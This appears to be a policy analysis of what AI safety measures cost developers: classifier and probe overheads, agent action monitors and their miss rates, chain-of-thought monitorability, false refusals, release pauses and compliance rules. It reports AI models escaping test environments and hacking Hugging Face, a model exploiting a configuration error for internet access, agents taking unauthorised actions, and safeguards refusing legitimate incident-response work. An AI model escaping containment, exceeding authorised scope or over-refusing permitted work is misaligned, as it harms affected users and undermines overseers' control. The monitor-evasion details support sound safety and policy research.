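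| Parameters of the guarded model | Overhead of a 4-billion-parameter filter |
|---|---|
| 4 billion | 100% |
| 27 billion | 15% |
| 100 billion | 4% |
| 400 billion | 1% |

The filter costs the same per token in every row, so a small company with a very large model would report a low percentage overhead, while a large company that serves a small model to free users would report a high one. Some small models may not need the filter, if they contain too little knowledge to help anyone build a weapon.

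The same issue affects Anthropic's 1% figure, which is the overhead the filter would add to Claude Opus 4 traffic. Anthropic built the production system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is from a smaller, cheaper line of models. If Sonnet needed a third as much computation per answer as Opus, the same filter would add about 3%.

A probe largely avoids the problem. A probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model needs about 377,000 operations per token. That is less than 0.001% of what the model itself uses, and about 1/21,000 of what the 4-billion-parameter filter uses.

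A small classifier gets much of the benefit of a large one by reading the main model's activations. In the earlier study of low-overhead monitors, the best probes detected harmful requests about as well as a separate classifier that added 2% overhead. Cunningham and colleagues also retrained just the last layer of the main model as a classifier, which had an assumed overhead of 4.25% and performed about as well as a separate classifier that added 25%. They had to assume the overheads of the probes and the retrained layer because the real ones depend on confidential details of Anthropic's models.

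Using a probe requires reading the model's internal activations. The model's developer can do this, and so can anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers. A company that pays for access to another developer's model normally receives only its answers, so it has to use separate classifiers.

Such a company can still save money with a cascade. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested models that screen legal contracts for hidden instructions aimed at AI systems. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 read every contract, and the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed only those that Haiku flagged. At list prices, Opus alone would have cost 6.5 times as much as the cascade, which cost 0.02 cents more per contract than Haiku alone. The cascade raised no false alarms on ordinary contracts, and the second check didn't reduce the share of attacks caught.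 These results support Anthropic's claims about cascades, and any customer can check the prices, but screening contracts is a much narrower task than filtering a chat service.

### OpenAI's 16%

OpenAI's figure of up to 16% for some launches is a share of total computation. At that maximum, safety reasoning added 16 units of computation to every 84 units of other work, an overhead of about 19%. OpenAI doesn't define "total compute" precisely, and 16% is a maximum, so its usual overhead is probably lower. Still, a leading developer was willing to run safety checks with nearly as much overhead as Anthropic's first classifiers.

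The expense comes from using reasoning models as classifiers. OpenAI also checks images and videos repeatedly during generation, so it can stop unsafe ones before they are finished. One user request can therefore lead to several checks.

OpenAI's small classifiers select material for its reasoning model by topic, such as biology, whereas the first stage of Anthropic's cascade detects attempts to obtain forbidden information. A topic filter also forwards harmless material such as a student's biology homework, so the second stage may have more of it to process.

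OpenAI sometimes delivers an answer before reviewing it. This spares the user a wait, but the review takes as much computation as it would before delivery. It could cost less if OpenAI ran it when chips would otherwise be idle. Reviewing after delivery also means the user may read part of a harmful answer before OpenAI intervenes.

A smaller reasoning model may be good enough for many checks. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares two open-weight classifiers with OpenAI's internal one. When they had to apply several policies to the same text and get all of them right, the internal model succeeded 52% of the time, the larger open model 46% and the smaller one 44%. On public collections of user messages, the three scored within about two percentage points of one another. A developer could use the smaller model for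 clear cases and save the best one for text that several policies might cover.

### What the saving is worth in competition

In the earlier example, one firm's unit cost rose by 10% while its rival's stayed the same. The table repeats the calculation with the published overheads, assuming that inference makes up the whole unit cost.

| Overhead paid by one firm | Payer's profit | Rival's profit | Payer's share of output |
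|---|---|---|---|
| 23.7% (Anthropic, 2025) | −68% | +43% | 32% |
| 19% (OpenAI, some launches) | −57% | +34% | 36% |
| 10% (earlier example) | −33% | +17% | 43% |
| 1% (Anthropic, 2026) | −4% | +2% | 49% |

At a 23.7% overhead, a firm that filtered alone would lose about two-thirds of its profit, and its market share would fall to a third. At 1%, the loss is small enough for other differences between the products to hide it. The example assumes thin margins and customers who switch easily. If the firms' unit cost is 0.2 instead of 0.5, which gives them a starting gross margin of 58%, the firm that filters loses 20% of its profit at the higher overhead and 1% at the lower.

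Anthropic spent $2.38 billion serving paying customers in the first half of 2026. An overhead of 23.7% on that amount would be $564 million, compared with $24 million at 1%. That difference gives even a company with an 85% gross margin a strong financial reason to look for a cheaper filter.

### Does research turn a per-unit cost into a fixed one?

Anthropic replaced most of a recurring cost with spending on research, which should favour large developers. The size of that advantage depends on the cost of the research, which Anthropic hasn't published.

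*Constitutional Classifiers++* has 29 authors. If each of them spent three months on it and cost the company $500,000 a year, the staff cost was about $3.6 million. Reducing the overhead from 23.7% to 1% saves 22.7% of inference spending, so any developer that spends more than about $16 million a year on inference would recover that cost within a year.

MiniMax had $95.8 million in direct costs in the first half of 2026. If all of that went to inference and MiniMax needed the same filter, it could recover the $3.6 million in about a month. The next table assigns the full research cost to that half-year.

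| Share of revenue, first half of 2026 | Anthropic | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with a 23.7% overhead | 3.5% | at most 19% |
| Filter with a 1% overhead | 0.15% | at most 0.8% |
| Research costing $3.6 million | 0.02% | 3.1% |
| Research and cheaper filter together | 0.17% | at most 3.9% |

The research reduces the burden on both companies but widens the relative gap between them. MiniMax's burden is at most about 6 times Anthropic's with the expensive filter and about 23 times with the cheap one. MiniMax would still prefer to pay 4% of its revenue instead of 19%, even if its larger rival saved proportionately more. The saving is too small to cover the cost of the research only for developers with very little traffic.

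The $3.6 million figure leaves out failed experiments, computing and the outside testers. If the true cost were ten times as high, a developer would need to spend about $160 million a year on inference to recover it within a year. MiniMax's direct costs were running at about $190 million a year, so it would only narrowly exceed that threshold.

Published research reduces this advantage of size. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) builds on Anthropic's published work on probes. The paper comes from Google DeepMind, which isn't a small developer, but it presents the team's experience as a case study for other companies.

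Their results are also the best evidence that the saving isn't unique to Anthropic. They warn that using a comparably capable model to monitor every interaction could double the cost of serving users. They trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks and compared them with Gemini models prompted to do the same task. The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade of a probe and Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since deployed such probes in Gemini.

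Kramár and colleagues also found that the published methods didn't transfer easily. Harmful requests can be hidden in very long prompts, for example among hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of these requests. Training a probe directly on long prompts solved most of the problem but made training 22 times as expensive. The team eventually designed probes that learned from short prompts and worked almost as well on long ones.

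A developer that starts today can copy those designs, but it has to train its own probes. A probe is trained on the activations of one particular model, so the developer must train and test it again for each new model. This per-release cost is modest if training data and software carry over, but large if the company repeats the full programme of outside testing. Anthropic estimates that testers spent 1,736 hours trying to defeat its production system.

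Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, an AI system that proposes and tests changes to computer code, to search for better probe designs. One of its designs performed about as well as the researchers' own best design. If this works more generally, a small company may need fewer specialists to build a good filter, although it must still pay for the search's computation.

### New risks and unverified figures

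Filtering can become expensive when a developer covers more than one danger. Anthropic's classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer that also wants to block help with cyberattacks needs new training data and new tests. It may also have to escalate more requests to a larger model, because attackers' requests resemble those of people defending computer systems. In Kramár and colleagues' experiments, a cascade was most accurate when it sent about 8% of requests to the larger model.

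Extra probes add almost nothing to the cost of each request, but extra escalations raise it. If one risk area costs 1% of inference, ten areas with separate second-stage classifiers and no overlap between the flagged requests would cost 10%. Using one classifier for several areas would reduce the total. The same requests might also trigger several probes, in which case the developer would have to review them only once.

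Savings can also lead a developer to buy more protection. Anthropic adopted the exchange classifier despite its higher cost, then looked for ways to make it affordable. If checks become twenty times cheaper and a company uses ten times as many, its safety bill falls only by half. That may be good for the public, but a falling cost per check doesn't show how the total bill will change.

Most of these figures come from companies that want to show that their safeguards are practical, and each company chose a different baseline. Anthropic compares its filter with the cost of serving a model, OpenAI with total computation, and Google with the cost of using a large model as a monitor. In all of the figures, cascades and probes are much cheaper than checking everything with a large model, but the figures are too inconsistent to show which company has the lowest overhead. A cautious estimate of the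 overhead for a developer without Anthropic's engineers would be several percent rather than 1%.

### Agents need more checks

An agent that writes software or handles email can take hundreds of actions for a single request. A filter that reads only the request and the final answer would miss a harmful action in between, so the developer has to monitor the actions too. The cost per request can therefore rise even if each check gets cheaper.

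Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users to approve most of its actions. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a capable model in its own right. Using such a model for every action would be expensive, so Anthropic reduced the work in several ways:

- Actions that only read files, and edits inside the user's own project, don't need a check.
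- The first stage answers with a single token, which means either "block" or "allow". Only the actions it would block go to a second stage, which reasons about them.
- The second stage receives the same text as the first, apart from the final instruction, so it can reuse almost all the stored computation.
- The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions, which makes the text shorter.

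The last of these made the monitor cheaper and also improved its accuracy on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had authorised. When the classifier read the agent's explanations, they could lead it to classify a dangerous action as acceptable.

The second stage mainly reduces unnecessary interruptions for users. In a test on 10,000 real actions, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, and the second stage reduced that to 0.4%. But the complete system missed 17% of dangerous actions in a test of only 52, more than the first stage alone did. A developer could save money and catch more dangerous actions by dropping the second stage, if its users would tolerate about twenty times as many false alarms.

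At launch, customers paid part of the cost. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the feature might slightly increase token use and cost. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company stopped charging for the classifier on its individual and team plans in August 2026 and intended to do the same for other business customers. The checks still use computation, which Anthropic now pays for out of its margin on those plans. A rival with MiniMax's 18% margin would find it much harder to do the same.

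This monitor also saves customers work, which a filter against weapons instructions does not. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers approve or reject an agent's actions, and each tester saw one clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Those users chose the feature, so they may have been more productive anyway. But even a much smaller gain could be worth more to a customer than the cost of a few extra tokens per action.

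Long tasks make monitoring more expensive if the monitor rereads everything each time. Suppose each step of a task adds 1,000 tokens to the record. A monitor that reads the full record after every step reads this many tokens over n steps:

Tokens read = 1,000 × n(n + 1)/2

If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a monitor that rereads the whole conversation at every step reads 55,000 tokens over a 10-step task and about 5 million over a 100-step task, or 92 times as much. A monitor that reads only the latest step would read 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, respectively. Storing computation from earlier checks avoids most of the repetition. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) measured a monitor that reread the whole conversation without using the agent's stored computation, so it treats the measured overhead as an upper limit.

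Other monitors read a roughly constant amount at each step. The one in *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) used 2,300–3,400 tokens to prepare for each task and another 3,600–4,700 at every step, which comes to 362,000–473,000 tokens for a 100-step task. About 90% of the tokens were text that the monitor read, so the most promising way to reduce token use is to give it less to read.

Checking less often would also save computation, but the checks may then come too late to prevent harm. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, collected about 6,200 records of agents at work. In each harmful record, they marked when the agent first committed to something harmful and when it carried out the harmful goal. The median gap between the two was 10 messages when users had split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts, and 2 when the agent was following malicious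 instructions hidden in an email or other outside material. A monitor that checked every tenth message would usually be too late to stop harm from hidden instructions, so a developer that wants to prevent it has to pay for a check at almost every step.

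## Slower answers, refused requests and delayed releases

Some safety costs take the form of lost sales. A customer who waits too long for an answer, gets a refusal or wants a model that hasn't been released yet may buy from a rival, and the developer's accounts show only lower revenue. A developer's size changes this burden only if it changes the percentage of sales lost.

### Slower answers

Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* converts lost quality into the extra inference needed to make up for it, so always generating a second answer is a 100% tax. Suppose alignment lowers a model's success rate from 80% to 70%. Two attempts at every task would raise it to 91%, if the attempts are independent and the developer can pick the better answer. Getting back to 80% takes a second attempt on only 48% of tasks, which is a 48% tax. If the developer can recognise a failure before trying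 again, for example by running tests on computer code, it needs to retry only about half of the failures, and the tax falls to 14%. Extra attempts don't help when the model refuses the request or lacks the necessary knowledge, because it will usually fail the same way again.

This measure counts the developer's computation, not the user's time. The two can differ widely:

| Measure | Extra computation | Extra wait for the user |
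|---|---|---|
| Two answers generated side by side | 100% | Almost none |
| Reasoning for twice as long | About 100% | About as long again |
| Checking the answer after delivery | Depends on the checker | None |
| Asking the user to approve an action | Almost none | Until the user responds |

The time a customer spends waiting for an answer can cost more than the answer itself. Twenty seconds of a programmer's time at $60 an hour is worth 33 cents, far more than the price of a typical short answer. If the programmer does something else in the meantime, the delay costs much less.

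A developer may accept slower answers because they make a model easier to supervise. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, the steps they take towards an answer, and a monitor that reads it can catch misbehaviour that the answer alone would not reveal. For OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), researchers trained a family of models of different sizes, using about a hundred times as much computation in the initial training of the largest as in that of the smallest. They then trained all the models further on the same maths, science and coding problems and ran each with different amounts of reasoning. Thirteen evaluations measured how well a monitor could predict aspects of a model's behaviour, such as whether it had cheated or relied on a hint.

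A small model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than an equally capable large model that reasoned briefly. The researchers had expected this, because a large model does more computation for each token, so more of its reasoning can happen in its activations without appearing in the text. A developer could therefore replace a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer, but this would take more computation in total. OpenAI calls the extra computation a monitorability tax.

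OpenAI also uses the term for a loss of capability. Switching to the small model makes the answers worse than if the developer had spent the extra computation on longer reasoning by the large one. OpenAI describes this loss as small but doesn't give a percentage for either version of the tax. It trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well. The capability tests also resembled the training problems, so the trade-off may be different for other work.

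The tax can increase a user's wait by a larger percentage than it increases the developer's computation, as a hypothetical pair of models shows. By the rule of two operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters that writes 1,000 tokens uses 200 trillion operations. A model with 25 billion parameters that needs 6,000 tokens to do equally well uses 300 trillion, which is a tax of 50%. If the large model writes 50 tokens a second and the small one 150, the user waits 40 seconds instead of 20. OpenAI's comparison didn't consider waiting time.

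The same researchers tried a method that need not keep users waiting. After a model had answered, they asked it follow-up questions, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", and added the model's reasoning about those questions to what the monitor saw. This improved monitoring, especially when the original reasoning was short. A developer could wait until the user had received an answer, then ask the questions only if the answer was suspicious. OpenAI considers these results preliminary.

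Monitoring research can take a lot of compute even when no customer is waiting. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that new monitoring of its training runs and internal tests adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers. The company won't pass this cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The monitoring can also slow research, because OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm.

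This overhead grows with research instead of sales, so the burden is greatest for a developer whose research budget is large compared with its revenue. If half of the research computing in Epoch AI's 2025 figures had been inference under such monitoring, the overhead would have equaled 9% of Anthropic's revenue and 27% of MiniMax's. MiniMax might not need the monitoring, because OpenAI requires it only for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model in the summer of 2026.

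### Refused requests

A false refusal occurs when a safety measure blocks a legitimate request. The developer loses at least the value of that answer, and it may lose the customer's other business. Anthropic's latest classifiers against weapons instructions refuse only about 0.05% of traffic on average, but the rate can still be high for a few customers.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code, met such refusals in an emergency. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test for hacking skills escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security staff tried to analyse the attack with leading models through commercial APIs. They had to submit large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards, which "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", blocked the requests.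 The staff instead did the analysis on their own computers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. Fortune (2026) initially attributed the refusals to an unnamed leading American company, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, identifies the models that refused as Anthropic's.

Anthropic probably lost little money on the analysis. The larger risk is that security teams will keep an open model ready for the next emergency and begin to use it for other work. Because Hugging Face ran the model itself, it also didn't have to send any data about the attack to another company. Some customers might therefore keep using their own copy of an open model even if Anthropic stopped refusing their requests.

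The cost of refusals depends heavily on which customers receive them. For example, a developer might earn $100 million a year, with security companies providing 5% of its revenue but only 1% of its requests. It can choose between two filters that each wrongly refuse 0.1% of all requests. Customers tolerate occasional refusals, but half of the security companies leave if the developer refuses 10% of their requests.

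| | Refusals spread evenly | Refusals only for security companies |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate for security companies | 0.1% | 10% |
| Refusal rate for everyone else | 0.1% | 0% |
| Revenue lost from customers who leave | $0 | $2.5 million |
| Revenue lost from refusals to remaining customers | $0.1 million | $0.25 million |
| Total loss | $0.1 million | $2.75 million |

The two filters have the same average refusal rate, but one costs more than 27 times as much as the other. Refusing a free user's request may even save the developer money, since it avoids the cost of an answer that nobody pays for, although an annoyed free user is less likely to subscribe.

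Even a low rate of false refusals becomes noticeable in long tasks. If an agent makes 200 requests during a task, and each has a 0.05% chance of being falsely refused, about 10% of tasks will have at least one false refusal. In practice, false refusals probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so they would interrupt fewer tasks but affect the same customers repeatedly.

Before releasing Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI warned customers in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agents and tasks with no direct connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review a paused action and continue. But a task that a customer's software runs through the API stops, so an automated business process could fail overnight with nobody there to restart it.

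### Weaker models and restricted access

A developer can send a risky request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model launched in February 2026, by rerouting some requests that resembled hacking to the older GPT-5.2. In *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI predicted that this would affect "a very small portion of traffic". OpenAI keeps the sale, and a customer with a simple request may not notice the difference, but one who pays for the best model has more reason to object. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, one user complained that OpenAI was locking people out with false alarms about cybersecurity, though a single complaint can't show how often this happened.

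OpenAI also gave different customers different access. According to Fortune (2026), paid ChatGPT users could use GPT-5.3-Codex at launch, but OpenAI held back full access through the API, where customers could have automated the model on a large scale. OpenAI therefore lost sales only from customers who wanted to build the model into their own software. Under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, security professionals could apply to use its models for riskier work.

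A mistaken suspension can do more damage than a refusal. OpenAI warns API customers that it may temporarily withdraw their access to certain models after suspicious traffic, in which case their software receives an error instead of an answer. A company that has built a product on one of these models could then be unable to serve its own customers, most of whom did nothing suspicious.

OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking abilities more tightly. In tests that used tricks to get forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusals are correct and lose OpenAI no legitimate sales. But OpenAI also expected its safeguards to cause honest users "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch, and it let only a small group of testers use the most advanced cyber features.

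That restriction affected a business OpenAI wanted to expand. Forlini reports that the company considers defensive cybersecurity sales a critical source of revenue and a priority for its new chief revenue officer. The testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, so OpenAI could keep serving some of its most important security customers while others waited. OpenAI also applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky, so ordinary customers avoid some of the refusals.

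Large developers can afford this kind of selection more easily. Suppose a vetting programme costs $1 million a year and prevents the whole $2.75 million loss in the example above. At a 50% gross margin, it restores almost $1.4 million of gross profit, which more than covers its cost. A developer with the same mix of customers but a tenth of the revenue would recover less than $140,000 from the same programme. It would be better off accepting the lost sales, or might be tempted to drop the filter.

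Refused requests can also hurt a small developer more if its customers are all in one industry. If it sells only to security companies and refusals drive half of them away, it loses half of its revenue. A large developer with many kinds of customers would lose a much smaller share from the same refusals. But specialisation can help a small developer too, because one that translates novels will rarely receive a request that looks like hacking.

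The wider use of DALL·E 2's less restricted competitors is the main historical example of customers avoiding restrictions, but it is weak evidence. Leike presented it only as a correlation, and one of the competitors, Stable Diffusion, was free to download, which would have attracted users under any content rules.

### What a two-week delay costs

A company that stopped selling altogether for two weeks would lose 14/365, or 3.8%, of a year's sales, whatever its size. A developer that postpones a new model can still sell its old ones, so it loses only what the new model would have added:

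Lost revenue = days of delay × (daily revenue with the new model − daily revenue without it)

If a developer's existing models bring in $10 million a day and a new model would raise that to $12 million, a two-week delay costs $28 million, about 0.6% of a year's revenue at the higher rate. A developer a thousandth of the size would lose the same percentage from the same delay if its new model also raised revenue by 20%.

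A start-up that hasn't released anything earns no revenue until launch, so a two-week delay costs it everything the model would have earned in that time, or 3.8% of a year's sales if sales are steady. A small developer whose only model is out of date is in nearly the same position.

Delaying a release can do a developer more harm when rivals' releases limit how long its model stays competitive. Sevilla and colleagues count 127 days between the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and the release of GPT-5.2, which replaced it as OpenAI's flagship. If OpenAI had released both models two weeks later, GPT-5 would still have been the flagship for 127 days. But OpenAI can't postpone a rival's release. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5's base model within three months, and Sevilla and colleagues attribute GPT-5's short life to such competition. If that competition had forced OpenAI to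 release GPT-5.2 on the same date anyway, delaying GPT-5 by two weeks would have shortened its time as flagship by 11%.

OpenAI earned roughly $2 billion in gross profit in this period, and eleven percent of that is about $220 million. The true loss would have been smaller, because that profit came from all of OpenAI's models, and customers would have kept paying for the older ones.

A delay can also set back later models that build on the late one. If a company's entire growth moves back by two weeks, its revenue at any given time is lower by:

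Share lost = 1 − (growth factor)^(−14 / days in the growth period)

For a company that doubles its revenue every year, the loss is 2.6%. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, for a loss of about 5.5%. MiniMax's revenue in the first half of the year was about 2.4 times that of the previous six months, for a loss of about 6.5%. The two percentages are close even though Anthropic had well over a hundred times MiniMax's revenue. The percentage depends on growth, so a small developer loses a larger percentage only if it is growing faster.

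### Whether small developers suffer more

A developer must pay its staff and suppliers while it waits for a new model to bring in money. At the rate MiniMax lost money in the first half of 2026, two weeks of losses come to about $22 million, or 1.7% of its savings. A start-up with enough money for three months would spend 15% of it in the same two weeks. If that start-up needs a successful release to attract its next investment, a short delay could force it to close.

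The same safety work can also take a small developer longer. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused many uses of its models in research and checked each one before allowing it to resume. If such work takes one engineer 200 weeks, a hundred engineers could finish it in two weeks, while five would need 40. A small company has fewer systems to secure, so the gap would usually be narrower. A large company also can't speed up everything by adding staff, because some alignment work has to be done one step at a time.

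Rules for pauses could increase this disadvantage. According to The Next Web, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that a pause should give a company time to meet a safety standard rather than last for a fixed period. This makes sense for safety, since a two-week pause is too short if the work takes a month. But a company with fewer engineers would then have to pause for longer.

Most small developers have some protection because they are behind the leaders. They reach dangerous capabilities later, when they may be able to copy safeguards that others have tested. They also have less to lose from a rival's release, because customers who choose a model for its low price don't expect it to be the best. The most vulnerable company is a small one with a leading model, little cash and no other products.

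### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the largest developers, both paused training in 2026. Their experience shows how a large company limits its losses, but it doesn't establish how a small one would cope.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 7 August, it announced that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its safety policy. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. A spokesperson later told reporters that the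 release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks".

OpenAI kept selling its existing models during the pause. Fortune (2026) reported in August that work on customer products also continued. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release new models soon and said the pause affected later ones. Much of the lost revenue would therefore appear months afterwards, when it is hard to separate from the effects of rivals' releases and falling prices.

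OpenAI's August announcement mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure for lost customers or sales. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing for its investigation of the hack probably cost $4–15 million. That is at most about 0.15% of the roughly $10 billion OpenAI earned in a recent quarter, but it would be 3–13% of MiniMax's revenue for half a year. A company pays for an investigation once per incident, however many customers it has, so this cost is a smaller burden for large developers.

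In September, OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems and repaired the flaws they found.

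The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The pause also stopped internal use of the company's most advanced models, so researchers lost tools as well as training time. The two pauses add up to 25 days, or about 7% of a year, though they didn't stop exactly the same work.

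The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 in November. If that model took its place, customers waited only a few weeks longer for an improvement, and OpenAI lost the extra sales GPT-6.1 Astra would have brought in during those weeks. It may also have wasted some of the money it spent training the shelved model. A large developer with several models in preparation can replace one that fails its safety tests, but a developer that can afford only one training run a year might have to wait until its next run.

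*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic had initially argued that its safeguards made a slowdown unnecessary. Despite the pause, it released two new models in September.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the same quarter, but this is poor evidence that the pause drove customers away. The pause affected models that customers couldn't yet buy, and Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to models already on sale.

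The two companies also stopped work within weeks of each other, so neither gave the other much of a head start. If two rivals each release their next model two weeks late, each leads the market for as long as it would have without the delay. Only companies that didn't pause can gain an advantage, and only if they are close enough to catch up.

### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

Anthropic had already weakened its formal commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more capable models. Semafor reported that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

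A developer does lose less from a pause when it has a lead. If it is 60 days ahead of its rival, it can pause for 14 days and still release its model 46 days earlier. If it is only 5 days ahead, the same pause lets the rival release first. For 9 days customers can get a better model from the rival, and some who switch may not come back.

But the exception applies when competition is closest, which is also when developers are most tempted to skimp on safety. If every developer followed the same rule, two companies with equally advanced models could both continue without adequate safeguards, each because of the other. A small developer behind the leaders would never have to pause, however dangerous its model was.

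Anthropic can still pause voluntarily. It paused some of its training that summer, though it does not seem to have had a significant lead over OpenAI. How long such caution lasts may depend on how much it costs the developer. Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's August effort looked genuine, but expected its length and strength to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that a model is aligned.

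## How legal thresholds, shared tools and open weights shift the burden

Who has to pay for safety can matter as much as a developer's size. Market pressure limits how much safety a developer can afford when it acts alone. The law can require its rivals to pay for safety too, or exempt some of them. A small developer can use safety tools that a larger one has built, and a developer that publishes its model's weights leaves other companies to run the copies.

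### Who the laws cover

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate developers of the most capable models, using the same two tests of size. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

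According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the EU AI Act's stricter rules for general-purpose models start at 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These rules apply regardless of revenue, so even a small company with a model above the EU threshold must test it for serious risks and report serious incidents.

Some smaller developers may fall between the European threshold of 10^25 operations and the American one of 10^26. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million and one of 10^26 about $140 million. Denain and Wu estimate that MiniMax spent about $32 million on final training runs in twelve months, and Z.ai about $26 million. If either developer had spent all of that on one model, the model would have been above the European threshold but far below the American one.

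The state duties in the table come from the text of SB 53 in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the amended RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois text is the Senate's version of SB 315, so the final law may differ in some details.

| Duty | Who must comply | Type of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year | Large frontier developers | Fixed |
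| Report on risks from internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | Fixed |
| Hire an independent auditor every year (Illinois only) | Large frontier developers | Fixed |
| Help pay for the regulator (New York and Illinois) | Large frontier developers | Depends on how the state divides the bill |
| Publish basic facts about each new model | All frontier developers | Per-release |
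| Publish summaries of each new model's risk assessments | Large frontier developers | Per-release |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Per-incident |

The EU's testing requirement is also mainly a per-release cost. None of the duties in the table is a per-unit cost. Incident reports could become more frequent as use grows, but they should be rare because most kinds of incident count only if they involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe.

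A law can still indirectly make a per-unit cost compulsory. A large developer must comply with its own framework, so if it promises there to filter every request, it can't simply switch the filter off. In California, breaking that promise could bring a penalty of up to $1 million, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise little.

A developer operating in California, New York and Illinois can reuse most of its framework across the three states. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to the other two. The deadlines for reporting an incident differ more. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists 15 days for California and 72 hours for New York. A developer can meet both deadlines by always reporting within 72 hours, but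 a company with two safety engineers will find it harder to keep somebody on call than a larger one will.

### What compliance might cost

A rough estimate of paperwork costs comes from a proposed federal rule that would have required AI developers to report to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, officials expected compliance to take 333 hours in the first year. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is about $67,000, or 0.013% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million.

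The same analysis asked three chatbots to estimate the hours as if they were compliance officers, and their answers ranged from 280 to 1,140. The analysis concludes that official sources systematically underestimate costs, but the chatbots' answers are guesses, not measurements, and ChatGPT's estimate for this rule was lower than the official one. Even 1,140 hours would cost only $228,000 at the same rate. The version published on LessWrong, *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S*, warns that compliance estimates are "notoriously unreliable". These hours also cover reporting, so they are of little use for estimating the price of an audit or of the safety work that a framework promises.

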